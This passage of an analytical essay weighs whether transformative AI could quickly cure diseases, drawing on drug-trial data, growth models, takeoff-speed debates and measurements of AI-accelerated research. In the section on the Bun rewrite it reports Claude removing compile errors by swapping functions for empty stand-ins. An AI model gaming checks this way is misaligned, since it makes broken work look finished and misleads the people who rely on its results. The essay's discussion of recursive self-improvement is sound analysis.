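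### What has happened to AI-discovered drugs

Some drugs that companies found or designed with AI have now been through early trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90% of them passed phase 1, far more than the historical average. About 40% passed phase 2, which they considered ordinary. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 of 24 drugs in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. A result of 4 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 12% and 74%.

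Investors have seen an improvement in similar numbers. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, which sells investment data, compared a 40% success rate in phase 2, also from ten trials, with an industry average of 29%. PitchBook predicts that AI will help nearly double the success rate of investigational new drug applications, which companies file before they test a drug in people. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer phase 2 figure of 45%, again from limited data.

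*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while phase 2 mainly tests the theory about the disease. AI has probably made the molecules better. But some of the improvement may come from the choice of disease, because most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Understanding a disease well enough to choose the right target seems harder. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several disappointments, including a drug from Recursion that showed little benefit and the failure of BenevolentAI's lead drug, after which the company cut 30% of its staff.

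Rentosertib is among the most advanced AI-discovered drugs, and AI helped to find both its target and its molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico took about 18 months to go from the target to a drug candidate, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. The next trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) described in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. The 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20.3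 millilitres less.

That is encouraging, but the groups were very small. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a difference between the groups of anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about 250 millilitres, so the result could be chance. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive".

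Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years even if all goes well, which would be in 2029 or 2030. Since the first human trials began around the start of 2022, the drug would by then have spent about eight years in clinical development, almost exactly the usual time. AI may have saved a year or two at the beginning, but so far it hasn't made the rest noticeably faster.

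Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs, has not reached human trials. In January 2026, he moved their expected start from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The company says its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems of fitting drugs to proteins, but nobody has independently confirmed this, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, it still had only preclinical results to report. Drug companies are also cautious. In several partnerships with a headline value above $5 billion, they paid only 2% upfront, according to Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026).

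Whether any AI-discovered drug has won approval depends on what counts as AI-discovered. The FDA had approved none by October 2026, and its decision on zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval, is due in early 2027. Zasocitinib's discoverers used physics-based simulation alongside machine learning, and whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for COVID-19. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that a laboratory method first reduced 49 billion compounds to just over 100, and AI then picked nine of these to test, of which six worked well. The team finished the trials only three and a half years after finding the candidate. AI saved the team from testing some 90 molecules, which was useful but probably not the main reason for the speed, since COVID-19 patients usually recover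 within weeks, which allows trials to be short.

All these drugs came from systems that are far narrower than the AI the argument assumes and old by the field's standards. A drug that finished phase 2 in 2025 probably came from software written around 2020, and most drugs designed with 2026 models will not have phase 2 results until about 2030. The failures among the existing drugs are therefore weak evidence about what a transformative AI would do. Rentosertib's timetable is better evidence, because a smarter designer would have had to wait just as long for patients, unless the drug had been so good that it needed less testing.

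### A twelve-year programme, step by step

The table below starts with a twelve-year programme, the short end of OpenAI's range, and shortens it in three steps. The numbers are rough guesses.

| Stage | Years today | Thinking takes no time | Better candidates as well | Faster trials as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal safety tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
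| Phase 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaps between stages | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10** | **7** | **3.5** |

Instant thinking saves only two years, because the laboratory work and the trials don't change. Better drug candidates save another three, because chemists have fewer molecules to make and larger effects allow smaller trials, which enroll enough patients sooner.

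The last step depends mostly on money and permission. Companies would have to recruit at many more hospitals and prepare each phase before the previous one had finished, risking money on preparations they might not use. Regulators would have to read results as they came in. Some of this already happens in Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee agrees. People in the industry told Teslo that these trials begin about twice as fast as in the United States. An AI could recommend such changes, but governments would have to make them. The COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, so 3.5 years isn't a minimum either.

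This last step matters much more if finding a drug takes Amodei's "few tries". Suppose two candidates fail in phase 2, and developers need to understand each failure before they can design the next drug. With better candidates but today's trials, each failure takes 3.5 years and the success takes seven, so the whole search takes 14 years. With faster trials, each failure takes two years and the search takes 7.5, within Amodei's range of five to ten years. But if it takes three years to see whether a drug has worked against the disease, and no trustworthy marker exists, phases 2 and 3 last at least three years each. The same three attempts would then take 17 years, even with faster trials.

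## Why many economists expect the slowest tasks to set the pace

Instant thinking saved only two years of the twelve-year drug programme, and many economists expect similarly limited savings across the whole economy. This is the main objection to premise 3, the claim that no other slow task holds back the overall process.

Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that is essential to output. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development, published in 1993, and Charles Jones of Stanford University has since applied the idea to AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not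 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

The speed-up formula for research projects only adds up the steps of one project, so it can't describe a whole economy. In an economy, people can also use more of one thing to make up for having less of another, and the economists' model allows for this.

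### Essays and buildings

In a Gradient essay comparing AI to the internet, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. They suggest that if AI made writing a hundred times faster but didn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

How much the economy grows depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much people switch from one thing to another when prices change. If σ is 0.5 and essays become 10% cheaper relative to buildings, people use about 5% more essays per building, so they spend a smaller share of their income on essays. If σ is above one, they spend a larger share.

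Economists often combine tasks into total output with this formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task *i*. When σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and for two tasks the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If an economy produces 100 units each of writing and construction, output is 50, a number that is useful only for comparison. If writing rises a hundredfold to 10,000 units, output rises to 99, which is very close to Ramani and Wang's guess. Even unlimited writing would raise output only to 100. If σ were 2, the same increase in writing would make output about 30 times larger, and more writing could keep raising output without limit.

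In the σ = 0.5 case, writing also falls from half of all spending to about 1%. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Industries that improve quickly become a small part of the economy, and slow ones make up most of the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI in 2019. They concluded that whatever is essential and hard to improve could still limit growth, however good machines became at everything else. They also showed that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and new ideas.

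### What free tasks would add

The same formula shows how much richer an economy would become if AI did some of its tasks for nothing. Let *A* be the amount of the tasks that AI takes over and *B* the amount of all the others, and write ρ for (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one. Before AI,

Y^ρ = A^ρ + B^ρ

Dividing both sides by Y^ρ gives 1 = (A/Y)^ρ + (B/Y)^ρ. In a competitive market, the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output, so the two terms on the right are the shares of spending on the two groups. If the AI group's share is *s*, then (B/Y)^ρ = 1 − *s*.

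Now let *A* grow without limit while *B* stays the same. Because ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks to zero, so the new output is simply *B*. The gain is therefore

new output / old output = B/Y = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the new output as a multiple of the old.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
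| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also consider an AI that does half of all paid work for free. Wages are about two thirds of output, so this would make a third of the economy free. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, adds 19% to output. That matches σ = 0.2 in the table.

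These gains look small partly because the derivation keeps *B* fixed. If AI did the work of lawyers and programmers, many of them would eventually move into the remaining tasks, and *B* would grow. Suppose, at the other extreme, that workers are the only input and any worker can do any job. *B* then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), and the total gain becomes (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.3, making a third of the economy free would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%.

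The true figure probably lies between the two. Construction needs sites and machinery as well as workers, and changing occupation takes time. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, that a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician. It is therefore reasonable to assume a fixed *B* for the first year or two, but less so over a decade.

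### How poorly tasks replace one another

The last row of the table runs from about double to 8,000 times depending on σ, and economists have mostly indirect evidence about σ's value. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A survey of those studies favours an elasticity of about 0.3, and more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because firms that buy machines also change which tasks the machines do, which makes replacement look easier than it would be with a fixed division of work. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of one.

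Spending on computers is more direct evidence. The price of computing has collapsed since the 1970s, so if computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to about 3%. This is consistent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one.

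Programming is an early test of whether the argument applies to AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that releases of finished software rose by only about 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and maintain it, and AI may have helped less with those tasks. If σ is 0.5, these figures would fit a release in which coding makes up a little over a third of the cost. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and more code is not always better code. Downloads may also have been limited by a different weak link, the time people have to use new software.

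### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much automation has contributed to American growth and how much AI might add. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later because machines keep getting better at the task, while people mostly don't. They point out that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950.

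Government statistics cover output, wages and investment, but not when machines took over particular tasks. To estimate this, the researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed at least 100 tasks that the industry had always needed, such as attaching tyres in a car factory, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Across the private business sector, the estimates put average automation at about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

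From these estimates they calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Machines would have become much better at the third of the work they already did, but the other two thirds would have held output back.

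The 87% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the rate of automation those dates imply, the gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves almost no support for the argument that growth came from handing tasks to fast-improving machines. Changing σ matters less, but the share of growth that would have been lost without further automation still ranges from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk they gave in February on an earlier version of the work, puts automation's share of past growth lower, at "around half".

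Jones and Tonetti forecast the effects of AI with a model in which automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines improve at their historical rate, American economic growth would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

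In their fastest scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes can't actually become infinite, so this result only means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the rate the United States has averaged since 1870.

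Growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the slower scenario, though, the paths to explosion and stagnation look the same for the next 75 years, so it could take several decades to tell from growth statistics alone which path the economy is on.

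These numbers come from the March 2026 version, which carries a warning that they may change. In slides from May, Jones presented a revised fast scenario in which growth reaches 13%. This happens by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about whether this will take thirty years or five. Even his "slow" explosion would raise growth far above 3% a year, a rate no leading economy has yet exceeded for long.

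### Forecasts for the next few years

The lowest well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity is by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that he combined evidence on which tasks AI could do with estimates of the savings. He estimated that within ten years AI would take over about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and do them about 14% more cheaply. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

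Acemoglu's result is low because he expected AI to take over few tasks and to save little on each, so it doesn't depend much on weak links. He also relied on studies of the language models of the early 2020s. That is reasonable in a forecast of the next ten years, but his assumptions wouldn't hold for an AI that could do most of the thinking in the economy.

Korinek and colleagues estimate a wider range of effects. Output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the middle one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They assume that σ is 0.5, so even with weak links, output can grow very fast for a while if AI takes over a large share of tasks quickly.

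### Whether research can escape its weak links

Benjamin Jones has argued that research has weak links of its own, which could limit growth even if AI did much of the work. This matters because optimists might expect a transformative AI to use research to remove the other weak links. For example, thinking might account for two thirds of research spending. If AI made it free, with σ at 0.5 and everything else fixed, the formula for free tasks implies that research effort would only triple.

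MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that a century of progress in ten years would take at least 600 times today's research effort. Unlimited thinking alone could provide that only if thinking accounted for 99.8% of research spending. If σ were 0.75, 88% would be enough, and if σ were one or more, any share would be. Their allowance for experiments therefore depends on σ, which economists have barely measured within research. Laboratories could also grow during the decade, which would raise the limit, but expanding them 600-fold would be a very large construction programme.

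Several economists think growth could explode anyway. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu noted that the number of human workers grows slowly. If AI could do every job, investors could build more AI workers as they now build more machines. Output would rise, which would pay for still more workers and for research to improve them. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including bottlenecks in production, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was not justified.

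This argument requires machines that do physical work as well as thinking. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. The five premises assume an AI that does only the thinking, so it might not cause the change until it had designed good robots and someone had built them in large numbers.

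In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of fields in which progress in one helps the others. For example, better software speeds up computer chip research, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these two feedback effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields produces infinite growth within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

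Anton Korinek co-wrote both this simulation and the scenarios from Anthropic's institute, in which faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme case. The results differ because the scenarios leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios probably underestimate the effect for this reason. They also find that physical tasks still hold research back. Models of automated research can therefore produce either an explosion or almost no effect, depending on which feedback loops they include and how fast automation spreads through them.

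A weak link also need not be permanent. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which machines improve as they gather data. Under its assumptions, machines eventually do all the work, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. But this result concerns the very long run and gives no reason to expect the last task to be automated within a decade.

### How soon machines could take over the slow tasks

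Some critics of Jones and Tonetti accept that tasks are poor substitutes for one another but object to other parts of the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose number can grow as fast as people invest in them. Coey concedes that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

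Aiming research at the slowest task helps more when engineers know how to speed that task up. If pipetting held up a laboratory, an AI could design a better pipetting robot. Better engineering helps much less with a clinical trial, which has to wait for patients' bodies to respond to treatment.

Bayesian Investor keeps Jones's model but expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. The author argues that σ hardly matters once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy as a more likely limit. The author cites METR's measurements, which show a rapid increase in the length of the tasks AI can complete, and claims that physical tasks will follow the same pattern.

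That last step is doubtful because METR measured work on computers. Jones's examples suggest that the final part of a job can take a long time to automate. In 2005, driverless cars finished a desert race organised by the American military, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans turned out to be only part of the job. Neither case involved a machine as capable as a transformative AI, so both are better evidence about partial automation than about what such an AI would do.

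### One cure in a slow economy

All of these models forecast total output, which may change little when a problem is solved. Jones lists antibiotics among the great inventions of the last 150 years. They made many deadly infections curable, yet average American income kept growing at roughly the same rate, about 2% a year.

Under the formula for free tasks, if a disease takes up 0.1% of all spending, a free and perfect treatment adds about 0.1% to output when σ is 0.5. The treatment would be worth far more than that to patients, because output doesn't directly count extra years of life. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that better health and clean energy might matter more for human well-being than any effect of AI on growth.

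A single project can overcome some weak links by hiring workers away from other employers, but a whole economy has to make do with the workers it has. If curing a disease took 10,000 more laboratory technicians, a rich project could probably outbid other laboratories for them, and total output would hardly change. If a thousand projects tried this, they would soon run into the shortage that the growth models describe, so the models are a better guide to Hassabis's hope of solving "everything else" than to the prospects of any one cure. Money can't remove every weak link in a single project, though. For example, even the richest sponsor of an osteoporosis trial has to wait for patients to have fractures.

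## Whether one AI project with a small team could do it

A project rich enough to outbid other laboratories for technicians would still need the AI, computers to run it and people to decide what it works on. Premise 4 is that one organisation with few members could supply all of these. Its defenders usually argue that a small group could find the few insights that general intelligence requires, and that its AI would then improve itself faster than people could improve it. The project would gain a large lead over everyone else, and its few members would direct the equivalent of a vast workforce.

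The last step could happen without the others. A company that employed thousands of people to build its AI could put ten of them in charge of curing a disease.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the first three steps with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition of this as a rise in one AI's ability over weeks or hours, after which it could quickly deliver technologies that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky thought these would probably include molecular nanotechnology.

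Yudkowsky based his argument partly on human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and consist of much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. He inferred that a few changes to a design can greatly increase what it can do. He also pointed out that although human researchers can't redesign their own brains, an AI could redesign itself and then use its new abilities to do so again, a process called recursive self-improvement.

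He compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each atom that splits causes an average of *k* others to split. The reaction dies out if *k* is 0.9994 but keeps growing if *k* is 1.0006, as it was in Chicago in December 1942. A small improvement in how much AI helps AI research might make a similar difference. But he accepted that a program that can change itself won't necessarily keep improving. Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. It won a national war-game tournament two years running, then ran out of useful revisions.

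Hanson thought most progress consists of many small advances by many people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways. No single farm or factory took over the world during the agricultural or industrial revolution, because others copied or bought the improvements. An AI project would likewise depend on its rivals' ideas. If a project made 5% of the world's advances in AI and got the other 95% from outsiders, it would have to become 20 times as productive to keep its old pace after both sides stopped sharing.

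Events since 2008 support parts of both positions. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so a small team found an important idea. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which uses that design, credits more than 250 people. Yudkowsky was right that one general method could learn many skills, while Hanson put more weight on the slow accumulation of specialised knowledge. Hanson was closer to the truth about cost and the number of contributors.

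### Christiano's objection

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, argued against a sudden jump in AI capability. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be valuable, so other companies would invest heavily and leave few easy improvements for a small group to discover. He thought small ideas rarely have large effects until people have done much more work on them. As a test of his view, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

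This objection is weaker in fields that few people work on. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded. But AI now attracts more investment than almost any other technology, so a small group is less likely to find something important that everyone else has missed. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* reviewed arguments for a sudden jump by one project and found none of them compelling yet. But it suspected it was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave such a jump a substantial probability.

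Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction they disagreed on. In 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that they had reached it. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but the two companies did so within days of each other, as one would expect in a crowded field.

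### Byrnes's brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives a more extreme defence of the small project. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI and run it at human speed. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in AI 2027, a scenario based on language models.

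Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one have to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with much the same brain design invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes therefore thinks nobody would have to adapt a future AI to each new job. If a copy of the AI needed to learn industrial design or control an unfamiliar robot, it would work out how, as a person does.

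He concedes that important technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which might turn out to have a simple proof, though mathematicians had failed to find one despite a $1 million prize.

The brain is good evidence that general intelligence can run on little power and from a short set of instructions, but weaker evidence that researchers could develop an artificial version quickly. Those instructions came from natural selection acting on enormous numbers of animals, and a person still needs about twenty years of learning to become an engineer. Thirty person-years, the upper end of his range, is three years' work for ten people, so it isn't a sudden jump unless AI does much of the work.

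If Byrnes is right, a small team could build the AI more easily, but would find it harder to stay ahead because others could copy or rediscover its method. He expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it.

### Why human research teams have grown

Teams now do most science. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. By the end of the period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Good projects may attract more collaborators, so these figures don't prove that larger teams produce better work.

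The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher has to study longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists have to work together. American patent records fit this explanation. The average team of inventors grew by about 17% a decade, while inventors got their first patent at an older age and became less likely to change fields.

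Small teams still seem to have one advantage. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each paper by whether later researchers cited it in place of the work it built on:

disruption = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only its sources. If *i* is 60 and *j* and *k* are 20 each, the score is 0.4. Wu, Wang and Evans found that scores fell as teams grew. Small teams more often opened up new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Large teams also tend to cite more sources, which can lower their scores however original the work is, so the true difference in originality may be smaller.

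These results make it plausible that a small team could find a new idea for AI, but suggest that the team would need many more people to develop it. But these limits apply to people. If teams have grown because nobody can learn enough in one lifetime, as Jones argues, one AI could learn all the specialties a project needs, and its copies could divide the work. His figures would then be a poor guide to how many people would be needed alongside a transformative AI. The copies would still need the unwritten knowledge of people who run hospitals and factories.

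### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much one person can do with AI. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. He used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

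Sumner first discussed the project with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating the code. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied their corrections. The copies then fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the new program from compiling, and worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point Claude was removing errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins, and at another its copies were interfering with one another's files.

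If Sumner's estimate is right, the project took about one-sixtieth of the engineers' working days it would otherwise have needed. He and his team work at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the estimate isn't independent. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version was already in use. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

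This is strong evidence that one person can direct a large engineering job, at least when the result is easy to check. Sumner had a complete working program to copy and tests that made more than a million checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses his intense preparation. A team looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease has no working cure to copy, and trials of its attempts take years.

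### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

For a project to pull ahead through recursive self-improvement, AI has to speed up AI research as well as programming. Anthropic has published several figures that suggest it does. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work, however, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Engineers were merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, while models from 2025 did so half the time.

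None of these figures directly measures how fast AI is improving. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and leading a research task is different from choosing the right one. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR's estimate in November 2026 was slightly higher, at very roughly twofold. Both are far smaller than the jump Yudkowsky described.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities:

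strength of the loop = return to research × research effort gained from better AI × better AI gained from more efficient algorithms

The result works much like *k* in the nuclear pile. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the improvements shrink and the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A one-point rise on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

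The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best models had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.6. An outside improvement of 10% would lead to a further gain of about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. That would be useful, but progress would still depend on adding people and computers.

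The 9% may be too high, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and making an engineer more productive speeds up research as a whole by less. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is probably strengthening and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

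*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two further obstacles. Some of the gain from better AI may be lost in developing the next model, and improvements take time to speed up research. If half the gain were lost, a loop's strength would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Even a loop whose strength stayed above one could accelerate slowly if each cycle took months.

The improvement might also be narrow. An AI could rapidly get better at making code more efficient, because a computer can check the results, but improve little at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It might produce breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stayed slow. A project could then have a large lead in AI research and still be little closer to curing a disease.

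### Where AI researchers still fall short

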